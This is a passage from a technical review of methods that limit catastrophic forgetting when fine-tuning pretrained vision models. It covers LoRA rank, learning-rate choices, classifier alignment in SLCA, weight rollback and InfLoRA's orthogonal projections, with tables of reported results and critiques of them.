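The rank experiment used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 throughout. That rate is high for training pretrained weights directly, so the collapse to 12.7% may be due more to the learning rate than to the missing cap.

The rank also changed the update size. LoRA in its full form multiplies $BA$ by a constant, $\alpha / r$, where $r$ is the rank. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues set $\alpha$ to twice the rank, so that the multiplier was always 2, because a fixed $\alpha$ would have shrunk the steps at higher ranks. However, their choice makes the steps grow with rank. At the first step $B$ is zero, so only $B$ moves, and Adam moves each of its entries by about the learning rate $\eta$. If $B$ has $d$ rows, each of its $r$ columns then has length $\eta\sqrt{d}$. The rows of $A$ start as random vectors of some length $a$, nearly at right angles to one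 another, so the change in the weight matrix has length

$$\lVert \Delta W \rVert \approx 2\,\eta\,a\,\sqrt{d\,r}$$

With a common default for $A$, which gives $a \approx 0.58$, a first step at the full learning rate moves a 768 by 768 matrix by 0.032 at rank 1, 0.18 at rank 32, and 0.77 with no cap on the rank. Forgetting increases in the same order, so the experiment alone cannot show whether it depends on the rank or on how far the matrix moves.

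Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Take Only What You Need*, separated the two. They trained LoRA in both the image and text halves of CLIP and found that the length of the update for one task rose from 4.21 at rank 1 to 7.44 at rank 16. They then retrained with a penalty that kept the length near 3.8 at every rank:

| Rank | Accuracy gained on the new task | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.4 | 0.99 |
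| 2 | 22.9 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 24.9 | −0.16 |
| 8 | 24.9 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 22.9 | 0.10 |

When the updates were equally long, rank 1 learned least and forgot most, losing its usual advantage. Lu and colleagues also found that the strongest directions of each task's gradient overlap most with those of other tasks, which would make a rank-1 update more likely to interfere with them. All the differences in forgetting are below 1.2 points and come from a single new task with three runs per rank. The results are good evidence that a low rank helps mainly by keeping the update short, but they only weakly support the idea that rank 1 is harmful in itself.

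Their own method, CoDyRA, supports the same reading. It starts each task at rank 16, gives each of the 16 components a trainable multiplier, and pushes small multipliers to exactly zero. The average remaining rank was 8.3, close to that of rank-8 LoRA, but the update was about half as long (3.22 versus 6.25). Over a sequence of CLIP tasks, forgetting was 1.87 points with CoDyRA and 14.86 with rank-16 LoRA. After ten tasks, the weights had moved 7.51 from their starting point with CoDyRA and 50.11 with rank-16 LoRA.

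Forgetting also depends on which of CLIP's encoders is trained. When the model learned a dataset of textures with only its image encoder training, forgetting rose from 14.8 points at rank 4 to 18.4 at rank 16. With only the text encoder training, it fell from 3.5 to 2.0 over the same ranks.

### Rank in other experiments

Steele (2026), in *Subspace Geometry Governs Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, argues that forgetting hardly depends on rank when the tasks' gradients point in sufficiently different directions. For a ViT-Base trained on Split CIFAR-100 in ten tasks, forgetting was 8.6 points at rank 4, 13.5 at rank 8 and 12.7 at rank 16. Steele treats these figures as approximately constant because their spread is 18.5% of the mean, but forgetting was more than 50% higher at rank 8 than at rank 4. Steele also kept $\alpha$ at 16, so the multiplier fell from 4 at rank 4 to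 1 at rank 16. By the same calculation as above, the first step at rank 16 was half as long as at rank 4. Shorter steps at higher ranks could have masked part of the effect of rank.

Several methods with their own protections against forgetting show small or mixed effects:

- *Modulating Merging Strengths via Joint Loss Estimation for LoRA-based Continual Learning* (2026) reports only a slight drop in final accuracy, to 78.2%, when the rank rises to 64 on 20-task ImageNet-R.
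- In *OrthoSkillVLA* (2026), which trains a robot model on one skill after another, a rank of 64 forgot least. Raising it to 96 increased the forgetting score from 0.13 to 0.29 and cut the final success rate from 83.5% to 74.1%.
- *CLoRA* (2025) found the opposite in segmentation, where a ViT labels every pixel of an image. Rank 64 gave better results than rank 32, and higher ranks helped in the longer task sequences.
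- *Fine Tuning without Catastrophic Forgetting via Selective Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) needed a rank of 256 to see drops of about 3% and 4% in its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 experiments with a smaller ViT.

No single rank therefore limits forgetting in every setup, and a rank that works in one experiment may not work in another that uses a different multiplier, learning rate or set of layers.

Marchetta, Alessandroni and colleagues (2026), in *A Dynamical Theory of LoRA in Continual Learning*, analysed a two-layer network that learns two tasks in turn. When the second task depended on five features, raising LoRA's rank from 1 to 10 improved learning only up to a rank of about five, while forgetting kept growing. LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning only if the hidden units had not yet specialised in individual features of the first task. Once they had, LoRA reused and overwrote those units,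 and the two methods forgot equally.

Marchetta and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 on 50 classes of CIFAR-100, followed by five tasks of ten classes. Unlike Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues, they tuned the learning rate separately for each method. Accuracy on old tasks fell 11.9 points with rank-8 LoRA and 15.9 with full fine-tuning, but LoRA learned the new tasks less well, and final accuracy was 75.2% with LoRA and 74.5% with full fine-tuning. That gap of less than a point is far smaller than the 58 points between rank 1 and no cap on rank in the ViT. The networks and data differ, but the comparison adds to the suspicion that the ViT's collapse came largely from the learning rate.

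At every rank, about half of LoRA's update fell on the half of the channels that mattered most for the first task, as expected by chance. A low rank therefore does not keep the update away from the important channels.

### A linear model of frozen and trainable weights

A related design choice is how many weights to train at all. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, derive an answer for a linear model. What they call update magnitude is largely the number of trainable weights, which is different from the distance those weights move. In their model, the correct output for an example is

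$$y = x^\top u + z^\top q + \text{noise}$$

The weights $u$ are shared between tasks, and there are $p$ of them. The weights $q$ are specific to a task, and there are $p_2$ of them for the second task. The features $x$ and $z$ are random Gaussian numbers, and the loss is the squared error. The main results assume that $p_2$ is larger than $n_2$, the number of examples in the second task, so many different settings of the weights fit those examples exactly. The theory compares two training rules:

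- Frozen training keeps $u$ and makes the smallest change to $q$ that fits every new example.
- Initialized training makes the smallest change to $u$ and $q$ together that fits every new example.

Gaussian features give the loss the same curvature in every direction, so the old task's loss depends only on the squared distance between the current weights and that task's true weights. Without noise, He and colleagues' formula for forgetting under frozen training reduces to

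$$F = \frac{n_2}{p_2 - n_2 - 1}\,c \;-\; \frac{n_2}{p_2}\,g$$

with

$$c = r\lVert u_2 \rVert^2 + (1-r)\lVert u_2 - u_1 \rVert^2, \qquad g = r\lVert q_1 \rVert^2 - \lVert q_2 - q_1 \rVert^2$$

The subscripts on $u$ and $q$ mark the true weights of each task. The number $r$ is the fraction of the weight directions that the first task's examples did not determine. The penalty $c$ arises because the frozen weights are wrong for the new task and $q$ has to compensate. The benefit $g$ is large when the two tasks need similar values of $q$, so that examples from the new task also help with the old one.

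Setting the derivative with respect to $p_2$ to zero gives the best number of trainable weights. He and colleagues' expression simplifies to

$$p_2^* = \frac{n_2 + 1}{1 - \sqrt{c/g}}$$

which exists only if $g$ is larger than $c$. Take 100 new examples, a cost of 1 and a benefit of 4. The best number is 202, and forgetting there is −0.99. With 120 trainable weights it is 1.93, and with 1,000 it is −0.29. Training too few weights is harmful because they have to move a long way to fit the examples. In this model, a smaller number of trainable weights can therefore mean a larger update.

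Negative forgetting means that training on the second task improved performance on the first. The formula always gives a negative value at the optimum, so there is a best number of weights to train only when the new task can help the old one. If the new task's harmful effect exceeds its benefit, forgetting is always positive and shrinks steadily as more weights train. The derivation treats the lengths of $u$ and $q$ as fixed while $p_2$ varies, although moving a weight from the shared group to the task-specific one would change both.

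He and colleagues conclude that freezing is better when the tasks lie close together in weight space. Their formulas require more than that. If the shared weights $u$ are the same for both tasks and there is no noise, frozen training forgets less when

$$\lVert q_1 \rVert^2 > \frac{p_2}{p}\left(1 + \frac{p + p_2}{p_2 - n_2 - 1}\right)\lVert u \rVert^2 + \frac{1}{r}\,\lVert q_2 - q_1 \rVert^2$$

The theorem as printed multiplies the last term by $r$ instead of dividing by it. The factor in front of $\lVert u \rVert^2$ is always greater than 1, so the task-specific weights must contribute more of the signal than the shared ones, even if the two tasks are identical. In a pretrained network, by contrast, the frozen backbone usually contributes most of the signal.

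A pretrained network is closer to the case where the first task is already learned perfectly, so $r = 0$. Suppose there are 800 shared weights, 200 task-specific weights and 100 new examples, and the tasks differ by a squared distance of 1 in each group of weights. Forgetting is then 1.51 with frozen training and 0.20 with initialized training. Freezing always causes more forgetting when $r = 0$, because spreading the same correction over more weights makes the total movement shorter.

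The ViT experiment gave the opposite result. Training the attention matrices freely caused 63.3 points of forgetting, compared with 8.4 at rank 1. Two assumptions probably account for the conflict:

- Real networks don't have equal curvature in every direction, and Peng and colleagues found that new updates fall disproportionately along the steepest ones.
- The smallest exact fit is where plain gradient descent with small steps ends up in a linear model with squared loss. Adam moves every weight by a similar amount, so training more weights makes the update longer. Cross-entropy also never reaches an exact fit, so it keeps pushing on the weights.

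The number of trainable weights is also a poor predictor of forgetting among low-rank updates. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that a language model had 2.6% forgetting with LoRA in all layers (296,000 trainable weights) and 2.9% with LoRA in only two layers (51,000 trainable weights).

### Switching between freezing and full training

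He and colleagues' practical method chooses how many of the network's blocks to freeze without using these formulas. Before each new task, it computes the loss gradient on a sample of the new data and measures its cosine similarity to the previous task's gradient. If the similarity is above a threshold, the method freezes more blocks; if it is below, the method unfreezes some.

They tested this adaptive rule on nine-block ResNets. They also made the CIFAR-100 tasks more similar by sharing classes between them, and the CUB-200 tasks less similar by corrupting images. Each cell gives final accuracy in percent, then forgetting in percentage points.

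| Data | Initialized training | Frozen training | Adaptive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100 | 42.3 / 24.8 | 43.4 / 24.0 | 47.2 / 24.2 |
| CIFAR-100, more similar tasks | 43.8 / 22.5 | 44.2 / 20.8 | 50.2 / 20.0 |
| Split CUB-200 | 38.0 / 21.3 | 37.2 / 21.2 | 39.0 / 20.8 |
| CUB-200, less similar tasks | 37.2 / 23.2 | 37.2 / 24.0 | 41.3 / 22.8 |

Freezing reduced forgetting by 1.6 points when tasks were more similar and increased it by 0.8 points when they were less similar, which fits the theory's prediction about task distance. But the effects are small, and frozen and initialized training differ in final accuracy by little more than a point on every dataset.

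The adaptive rule had the highest accuracy on every dataset, mainly because it learned new tasks better. On Split CIFAR-100, its accuracy on tasks it had just learned averaged 67.3%, compared with 60.7% for initialized training, while its forgetting was only 0.7 points lower. On CUB-200 split into 20 tasks, its forgetting was 39.6 points, compared with 36.5 for frozen training, but its final accuracy was still 1.3 points higher.

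Some of the figures also conflict. By the paper's definitions, the drop from the average accuracy just after learning to the final accuracy cannot exceed the forgetting score, but for the adaptive rule on Split CUB-200, the drop is 21.7 points and the forgetting score is 20.8.

The paper does not report pretraining these networks. Their best accuracy on Split CUB-200, 39.0%, is less than half the 86.7% that Zhou and colleagues obtained from class means on a frozen pretrained ViT. A network that is still learning basic features can gain much more from training its blocks than a pretrained one can, so the adaptive rule's advantage may not carry over to pretrained networks.

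## Lowering the learning rate of the pretrained layers

When Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained without a rank cap, they used a single, fairly high learning rate, which may explain much of their ViT's collapse to 12.7%. *SLCA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tested the learning rate directly. It notes that the papers on prompts trained both the backbone and the head at 0.005 when they reported poor results for sequential fine-tuning. Its alternative, the "slow learner", trains the backbone at 0.0001 and the head at 0.01, a hundred times higher.

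They fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with stochastic gradient descent on four datasets, each split into ten class-incremental tasks. They used two versions of the network, one pretrained on ImageNet-21k with labels and the other on the smaller ImageNet without labels. The second was pretrained with MoCo v3, which trains a network to match altered copies of the same image. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

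| Pretraining | Dataset | One rate, 0.005 | Slow backbone | All data together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 41.8 | 88.9 | 93.2 |
| With labels | ImageNet-R | 27.0 | 71.8 | 79.6 |
| With labels | CUB-200 | 40.0 | 68.1 | 88.0 |
| With labels | Cars-196 | 27.6 | 49.7 | 80.3 |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 28.0 | 81.5 | 89.1 |
| Without labels | ImageNet-R | 45.8 | 64.4 | 72.8 |
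| Without labels | CUB-200 | 45.4 | 61.7 | 79.6 |
| Without labels | Cars-196 | 36.0 | 52.9 | 74.5 |

Lowering the learning rate of the pretrained layers improved performance by 16 to 53 points when the network trained on the tasks in sequence, but made little difference when it trained on all the data together.

However, the baseline scores with a single learning rate for all layers varied widely. With labelled pretraining, their standard deviations were 13.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 11.8 points on ImageNet-R. *A Unified Continual Learning Framework with General Parameter-Efficient Tuning* (Gao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the settings recommended for fine-tuning a ViT, and sequential fine-tuning scored 77.6% on CIFAR-100 and 40.4% on ImageNet-R. Much of the reported failure of sequential fine-tuning therefore came from one poor choice of learning rate.

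Older methods for reducing forgetting also improved at the low learning rate, but they added little to plain fine-tuning at that rate. On CIFAR-100, EWC rose from 47.0% to 89.3%, while plain fine-tuning with a low backbone learning rate reached 88.9%. On ImageNet-R, EWC, Learning without Forgetting and three replay methods with 1,000 stored images all scored below plain fine-tuning.

### How a low rate limits movement

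With plain gradient descent, the distance the backbone travels cannot exceed the sum of its steps:

$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert \;\le\; \eta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert g_t \rVert$$

Ten CIFAR-100 tasks take about 8,000 steps at the batch size and training length in these experiments. If the gradients had an average length of 1, the weights could move at most 40 at a learning rate of 0.005 and 0.8 at 0.0001. By the quadratic estimate, a move 50 times shorter in the same direction increases the loss on the old tasks 2,500 times less. The real reduction is smaller, because a backbone with a lower learning rate fits the new images more gradually and its gradients stay large for longer.

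The head's higher learning rate also helps, because the head soon corrects its own errors, and smaller errors produce smaller gradients in the backbone. In the two-layer example with pretrained weights (0.6, 0.8), training keeps $b^2 - r v^2$ constant, where $b$ is the first backbone weight, $v$ is the head, and $r$ is the backbone's learning rate divided by the head's. With equal rates and a head starting at zero, $b$ rose from 0.60 to 1.18 and the output for the untrained input was 0.81 instead of 1.6. With $r = 0.01$, $b$ rises only to 0.63, the head reaches 1.91, and the output is 1.52.

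These experiments used stochastic gradient descent. Adam's steps at the same learning rate are usually much longer.

Zhang and colleagues use the term "progressive overfitting" for the way the backbone fits each task in turn and loses the general features it started with. *SLCA++* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an extended version of their paper, describes the gradient as a sum of three parts, which serve the new task, the old tasks and the pretrained knowledge. They conjecture that pretraining supplies the last two parts, and that the first part masks them when the learning rate is high. This is more a metaphor than a derivation, because a lower learning rate shrinks all three parts equally. The distance argument explains the results without these extra terms.

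### What a very low rate costs

The extended paper also tries several backbone rates, with the head's rate fixed at 0.01. The figures are final accuracies in percent.

| Pretraining | Dataset | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 | 0.000001 | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 83.0 | 88.9 | 88.8 | 85.1 | 63.8 |
| With labels | ImageNet-R | 70.4 | 71.8 | 62.6 | 53.6 | 34.6 |
| With labels | CUB-200 | 60.0 | 68.1 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 60.4 |
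| With labels | Cars-196 | 15.7 | 49.7 | 30.7 | 24.9 | 24.5 |
| Without labels | CIFAR-100 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Without labels | ImageNet-R | 68.7 | 64.4 | 59.2 | 54.5 | 52.0 |
| Without labels | CUB-200 | 68.6 | 61.7 | 56.5 | 55.1 | 55.5 |
| Without labels | Cars-196 | 58.4 | 52.9 | 43.6 | 41.7 | 43.2 |

On Cars-196, a learning rate of 0.000001 gave almost the same accuracy as a frozen backbone, so adapting the features at that rate had almost no benefit. Lowering the rate from 0.0001 to 0.000001 reduced accuracy by 18 points on ImageNet-R, which includes drawings and graffiti, but by only four points on CIFAR-100.

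The best learning rate also depends on how the backbone was pretrained. The backbone pretrained without labels scored four to seven points higher at 0.001 than at 0.0001 on three of the four datasets, so the default rate was too low for it. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view that features learned without labels need larger changes.

The frozen column is harder to interpret. A learning rate of 0.000001 hardly changes the pretrained weights, yet it beat the frozen backbone by 21 points on CIFAR-100 with labelled pretraining. This suggests that some of the gap comes from how the head trained, as it did in the L2P experiments.

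### Leaving old classes out of the loss

Zhang and colleagues investigated why the slow learner was still less accurate than a model trained on all the tasks together. After each task, they froze the backbone and trained a new linear classifier on all the classes. The new classifier's accuracy tended to rise as the backbone learned more tasks. After the last task, it nearly matched joint training and far exceeded the head trained in sequence, especially on birds and cars, so most of the remaining gap came from the head.

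The bias towards recent classes arises because new images keep pushing down the rows of absent classes. A simple remedy is to leave those classes out of the softmax. Caccia and colleagues do this only for new images:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}}(\text{replayed images},\ \text{all classes seen}) + L_{\text{CE}}(\text{new images},\ \text{classes in the new batch})$$

If the new batch contains tulips and roses, the softmax for a tulip photograph covers only those two classes. The error at the sedan logit is therefore zero, so the photograph neither lowers the classifier's sedan weights nor pushes its own features away from them. The network learns to separate tulips from sedans later, when stored images of both appear in the replayed part of a batch.

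This asymmetric loss raised final accuracy from 19.8% to 25.8% on CIFAR-100 in 20 tasks, and from 18.2% to 22.7% on Mini-ImageNet, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. It also helped when one task blended gradually into the next. But its benefit overlaps with that of data augmentation, which trains on randomly altered copies of the images. With augmentation, the 16-point gain on the five-task sequence described earlier shrank to 6.7 points. Leaving classes out of the replayed part as well is too restrictive. SS-IL, which separates the old and new classes in both parts, learned the current task poorly and scored 41.1% with the largest memory, compared with 52.2% for the asymmetric loss.

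SLCA trains only the classifier rows for the current task's classes and stores no old images. Its loss therefore never compares classes from different tasks, such as tulip and sedan, so their rows can end up on different scales.

### Classifier alignment

SLCA makes up for the missing comparison after training, in five steps:

1. After each task, it runs that task's training images through the backbone and collects their feature vectors.
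2. For each class, it stores the mean of these vectors (768 numbers) and their covariance, a 768 by 768 table of how the features vary together. It then discards the vectors.
3. Before testing, it treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with the stored mean and covariance, and draws 256 artificial feature vectors from it.
4. It retrains the head on the artificial vectors of all classes together, while the backbone stays fixed. Every class now has the same number of examples, so no row receives only downward pushes.
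5. During this retraining, it divides each vector of logits by its own length.

The Gaussian assumption is reasonable because a well-pretrained backbone tends to place each class in a single cluster. The last step, logit normalisation, changes the loss to

$$L = -\log \frac{e^{\,l_y / (\tau \lVert l \rVert)}}{\sum_c e^{\,l_c / (\tau \lVert l \rVert)}}$$

where $l$ is the vector of logits, $y$ is the correct class and $\tau$ is 0.1. The scaled logits always have length 10. With ordinary cross-entropy, changing the logits from (2, 1, 0) to (20, 10, 0) reduces the loss from 0.41 to almost zero if the first class is correct, even though the prediction is the same. With normalisation, both give 0.01. The head therefore cannot reduce its loss by becoming more confident, only by changing how the classes compare.

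Alignment takes between 0.67% and 5% of the total running time. Storage is a bigger burden, since full covariances for 100 classes take 59 million numbers, over two thirds as many as the backbone has weights. Keeping only each feature's variance cuts the total, including the means, to 0.18% of the backbone, and lowers accuracy by at most 0.61 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.83 on ImageNet-R. Accuracy fell much more, by 27.9 points on CIFAR-100, when Zhang and colleagues aligned the head while the backbone was still training.

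### What each part contributes

The table separates the two parts for the backbone pretrained with labels. "Aligned" includes logit normalisation, and the figures are final accuracies in percent.

| Backbone | Head | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R | CUB-200 | Cars-196 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Trained in sequence | 63.8 | 34.6 | 60.4 | 24.5 |
| Frozen | Aligned | 75.6 | 51.8 | 83.7 | 53.4 |
| Slow | Trained in sequence | 88.9 | 71.8 | 68.1 | 49.7 |
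| Slow | Aligned | 91.5 | 77.0 | 84.7 | 67.7 |

When the backbone was trained at a low learning rate, aligning the head added 2.7 points on CIFAR-100, 5.2 on ImageNet-R, 16.6 on birds and 18.0 on cars. Logit normalisation accounted for at most 2.6 points of these gains, and it slightly lowered the score on cars. With an aligned head, training the backbone added 25 points on ImageNet-R but only one on birds. When the backbone had been pretrained without labels, training it added 11.6 points on ImageNet-R, about three on CIFAR-100 and cars, and nothing on birds.

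Even these figures probably overstate the benefit of training the backbone slowly. The gain on CIFAR-100 is about eight points, not 16, when measured against Janson and colleagues' frozen class means. On bird images, SLCA scored two points below the frozen class means in Zhou and colleagues' tests, although the two groups may have divided the images differently. The evidence for training the backbone is strongest on ImageNet-R, where SLCA scores more than 20 points above class means.

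### A slow average of the trained module

Gao and colleagues slow down the weights in a different way. Their method, LAE (Learning-Accumulation-Ensemble), keeps the pretrained ViT frozen and trains one small module, such as an adapter or a LoRA, on every task in turn. After the first task it copies the module, and after every later training step it moves the copy slightly towards the trained one:

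$$\theta_{\text{copy}} \leftarrow \alpha\,\theta_{\text{copy}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{trained}}, \qquad \alpha = 0.9999$$

If the trained module stopped changing, the copy would need about 6,900 steps to cover half the distance to it. At test time, LAE runs each image through the network once with each module and takes the higher of the two probabilities for each class. The trained module should do better on recent tasks and the copy on older ones.

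LAE also starts each task by training only the new head rows, for three of the five epochs on CIFAR-100 and 30 of the 50 on ImageNet-R. This step produced the largest gain. On ImageNet-R in ten tasks, a single adapter trained through the whole sequence scored 57.1%, and training the head first raised this to 70.3%. The slow average added about two more points, giving 72.8% when the slow copy was tested alone and 72.5% when the two modules were combined.

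Łapacz and colleagues found no benefit from head-first training in a task sequence, but their network started from random weights. LAE's result supports Kumar and colleagues' prediction that head-first training helps when the features are already good, though not conclusively, because freezing the module for 30 epochs also removes 60% of its training steps.

The copy may not need to learn much from later tasks. When $\alpha$ was set to 0.99999, the copy moved ten times more slowly than at the usual setting, but accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7%. A module that stays close to its state after the first task seems to be enough. This is consistent with the success of APER, which adapts only on the first task.

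Different types of module learn at different speeds. A prefix, the kind of prompt that DualPrompt uses, receives much smaller gradients than an adapter because its vectors get only a small share of the attention. Without LAE's additions, the slower prefix scored 69.0% on ImageNet-R, 12 points above the larger of the two adapters tested. With LAE's additions, all the modules scored between 71.8% and 72.7%, so learning speed explains most of the original difference.

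In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, SLCA beat LAE by 4.3 points on ImageNet-R, 7.2 on birds and 15.3 on cars. LAE has no alignment step, which probably accounts for much of the gap on birds and cars.

### Rolling the weights back

A low learning rate makes each step shorter but doesn't pull the weights back if they drift. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One Step Learning, One Step Review*, add such a pull to the optimiser. Their method, OLOR, follows every training step with a small move towards the pretrained weights $\theta_0$:

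$$\theta_t = (1-\lambda)(\theta_{t-1} - \eta\, g_t) + \lambda\,\theta_0$$

Suppose the gradient moves a weight the same distance in the same direction at every step. Without rollback, the weight is 1,000 step lengths from its starting value after 1,000 steps. With $\lambda = 0.01$, it never gets more than 99 step lengths away, because at that distance rollback cancels each new step. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is nine step lengths.

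L2-SP, which penalizes distance from the pretrained weights, has a similar aim. Huang and colleagues object that it calculates the penalty from the weights before the current step, so it lags behind. With plain gradient descent the difference is tiny, since at $\lambda = 0.01$ rollback only shortens the gradient step by 1%. The difference is larger with Adam, because Adam rescales the penalty's gradient along with the rest of the gradient, while OLOR applies its pull outside that rescaling.

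The strength of the pull decreases with depth. For layer $i$ of $n$ it is

$$\lambda_i = \iota_2 + \left(1 - \frac{i}{n}\right)^{\gamma} (\iota_1 - \iota_2)$$

where $\iota_1$ and $\iota_2$ are the strongest and weakest levels and $\gamma$ sets how quickly the pull fades. With $\iota_1 = 0.1$, $\iota_2 = 0$ and $\gamma = 4$, it is 0.00625 halfway through the network. The reasoning is that early layers detect colours and textures, which most tasks share. Moser and colleagues' curvature measurements give another reason to protect the early layers.

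In single-task fine-tuning of a ViT-B, OLOR beat both full fine-tuning and L2-SP on all eight classification datasets. It reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 87.8% for full fine-tuning, and 82.0% on cars, compared with 75.6%. With ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, the gains on these two datasets were only 0.1 and 0.3 points. Huang and colleagues chose the rollback settings separately for each dataset, and the strongest rollback level ranged from 0.0001 to 1.

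Only one of their experiments tests forgetting. They trained a network on photographs, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of things, then fine-tuned it on paintings of the same things. With OLOR the weights generally moved much less, and the network kept more of its accuracy on the earlier styles. They also recovered the old accuracy by moving a fully fine-tuned network's weights back to their starting values in 50 steps, but this was bound to happen because the last step restores the old network. They did not test class-incremental sequences, where a pull towards the pretrained weights would also undo some of what the network had learned from earlier tasks. *Neural Network Optimization Reimagined* (2026) adopts the same rollback rule for fine-tuning.

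### SLCA++ and later work

SLCA++ adds a second loss term that limits the influence of poorly predicted images. It also shrinks the stored means of older classes, because training on new classes tends to shorten the feature vectors of old ones. In a ten-task sequence, the first task's means end up at 85% of their original length. With alignment, the full method scored 91.7% on CIFAR-100, 79.8% on ImageNet-R, 86.1% on birds and 72.2% on cars, between 0.2 and 4.5 points above SLCA. Zhang and colleagues credit the new loss term for the gain, but they compare against scores from the 2023 version of SLCA, which did not shrink the means, so some of the gain may come from the shrinking.

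A smaller version trains 0.64 million weights instead of 86 million. It uses rank-4 LoRA for the large matrices and trains the biases, normalisation layers and class token directly. Its accuracy was within two points of the full version's on every dataset, and on cars it was higher, at 74.0%. Accuracy on cars dropped to 65.4% when the initial rows of $A$ were random instead of taken from the strongest directions of the pretrained matrix.

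The low rate also helped on DomainNet, where the classes stay the same but the image style changes. Full SLCA++ scored 61.2% there without alignment, compared with 50.6% for S-iPrompts, the better of two prompt methods tested.

Work from 2025 and 2026 has largely kept this recipe and tried to fix a weakness in it. SLCA measures each class's mean and covariance once, but the backbone keeps changing, so the stored statistics go out of date. *Compensating Distribution Drifts in Class-incremental Learning of Pre-trained Vision Transformers* (2025) fits a linear map from the features before a task to the features after it, and uses the map to update the old statistics. With this correction and a penalty on changes in the network's representations, sequential fine-tuning matched joint training on all the datasets tested. *Scalable Analytic Classifiers with Associative Drift Compensation for Class-Incremental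 Learning* (2026) instead records how far the features of a set of reference images have moved, and shifts each old class by the average movement of the references most like it.

Other methods change how the head learns or how the backbone accumulates tasks. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient Replay for Class-Incremental Learning with Pre-trained Models*, store a few memory vectors instead of covariances and balance the head during training, with separate limits on the size of updates from new images and from memory. *LCA* (2026) merges each task's changes into the backbone and still stores a mean and covariance per class. It had the highest accuracy on five of seven datasets and led the next best method by eight points on ImageNet-A. It is less clear how well LAE compares with other methods. The survey *Parameter-Efficient Continual Fine-Tuning* (2025) suggests that it may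 suit long sequences of very different tasks, but Gao and colleagues themselves tested no sequence longer than 20 tasks.

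## Keeping updates away from what old images use

A low learning rate shrinks every update, whatever its direction. Other methods let the weights move far, but only in directions that leave the network's response to old images unchanged.

A linear layer multiplies each input vector $h$ by a weight matrix $W$. Suppose a layer takes three numbers and returns two, and the old images only ever gave it the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1). Training on a new task then adds a change $\Delta W$:

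$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&2&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}10&-10&10\\20&-20&20\end{pmatrix}$$

The original weights turn the old inputs into (3, 1) and (2, 2). Multiplying $\Delta W$ by either old input gives (0, 0), so both outputs stay the same. $\Delta W$ is about 15 times as long as $W$, and making it a thousand times longer would still leave the old outputs unchanged. For a new input, (2, 0, 1), the output changes from (2, 1) to (32, 61), so the layer can still learn.

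The same holds for a deep network. If the first layer's outputs for old images don't change, the second layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up to the head. The flat weight in the earlier example still had some curvature, but here the old features don't change at all. Old classes can still lose accuracy through the head, as they do with a frozen backbone.

Ordinary gradient descent doesn't find such changes by itself. Each row of a layer's gradient is a multiple of the input, so a step on the new input moves the rows along (2, 0, 1). The product of (2, 0, 1) and the old input (1, 1, 0) is 2, so the old output changes too. The remedy is to split the new input into two parts:

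$$(2, 0, 1) = (1, 1, 0) + (1, -1, 1)$$

The part (1, 1, 0) lies in the plane of the old inputs, and the part (1, −1, 1) is perpendicular to that plane. If the update uses only the perpendicular part, the old outputs stay fixed.

### InfLoRA

Earlier methods such as gradient projection memory applied this principle to networks trained from scratch. Liang and Li (2024), in *InfLoRA*, adapted it to LoRA. In the product $BA$, the input meets $A$ first. If every row of $A$ is perpendicular to every old input, then $BA$ gives zero for old inputs whatever $B$ contains. (The paper swaps the letters $A$ and $B$.) For each new task, InfLoRA takes five steps in every layer that it changes:

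1. It runs the new images through the network and collects the layer's input vectors as the columns of a matrix $H$.
2. It removes the part of $H$ that lies among the old inputs. If the columns of $M$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span the old inputs, the remainder is $\hat H = H - M M^\top H$.
3. It finds the ten directions that account for most of $\hat H$ and makes them the rows of $A$.
4. It freezes $A$ and trains only $B$, which starts at zero, with a softmax over the new classes alone.
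5. It adds $BA$ to $W$ permanently and extends $M$ with directions that the new images used.

Liang and Li prove that training $B$ with plain gradient descent is equivalent to training $W$ directly and keeping only the part of each step that lies along the rows of $A$. The protection also holds when Adam rescales the steps, because the rows of $BA$ are combinations of the rows of $A$ whatever the value of $B$.

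In a real network the protection is only approximate. Each input to a ViT layer has 768 numbers, and together the inputs point at least slightly in almost every direction, so a subspace that held all of them would leave no room for new tasks. InfLoRA therefore extends $M$ only until it covers a set share of the inputs' squared length. On ImageNet-R this share starts at about 98% and rises to 100% at the last task. If 2% of an input's squared length lies outside $M$, the part outside is 14% as long as the whole input, and a large enough update can still cause forgetting through it.

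The ablations compare other ways to choose the fixed factor $A$. The figures are final accuracies on ImageNet-R in percent.

| Rows of $A$ | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.2 |
| Main directions of the new inputs | 67.0 | 57.9 | 40.7 |
| Random, but outside the old inputs | 75.9 | 74.6 | 68.8 |
| Main directions of the new inputs outside the old ones (InfLoRA) | 77.5 | 75.7 | 71.0 |

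Avoiding the old inputs gave most of the gain, up to 12.6 points over 20 tasks. Aiming at the new inputs as well added only one to two points. Aiming at the new inputs without avoiding the old ones did worst, by a wide margin in the longest sequence. These results fit Peng and colleagues' finding that new updates fall along the directions the old task depends on most.

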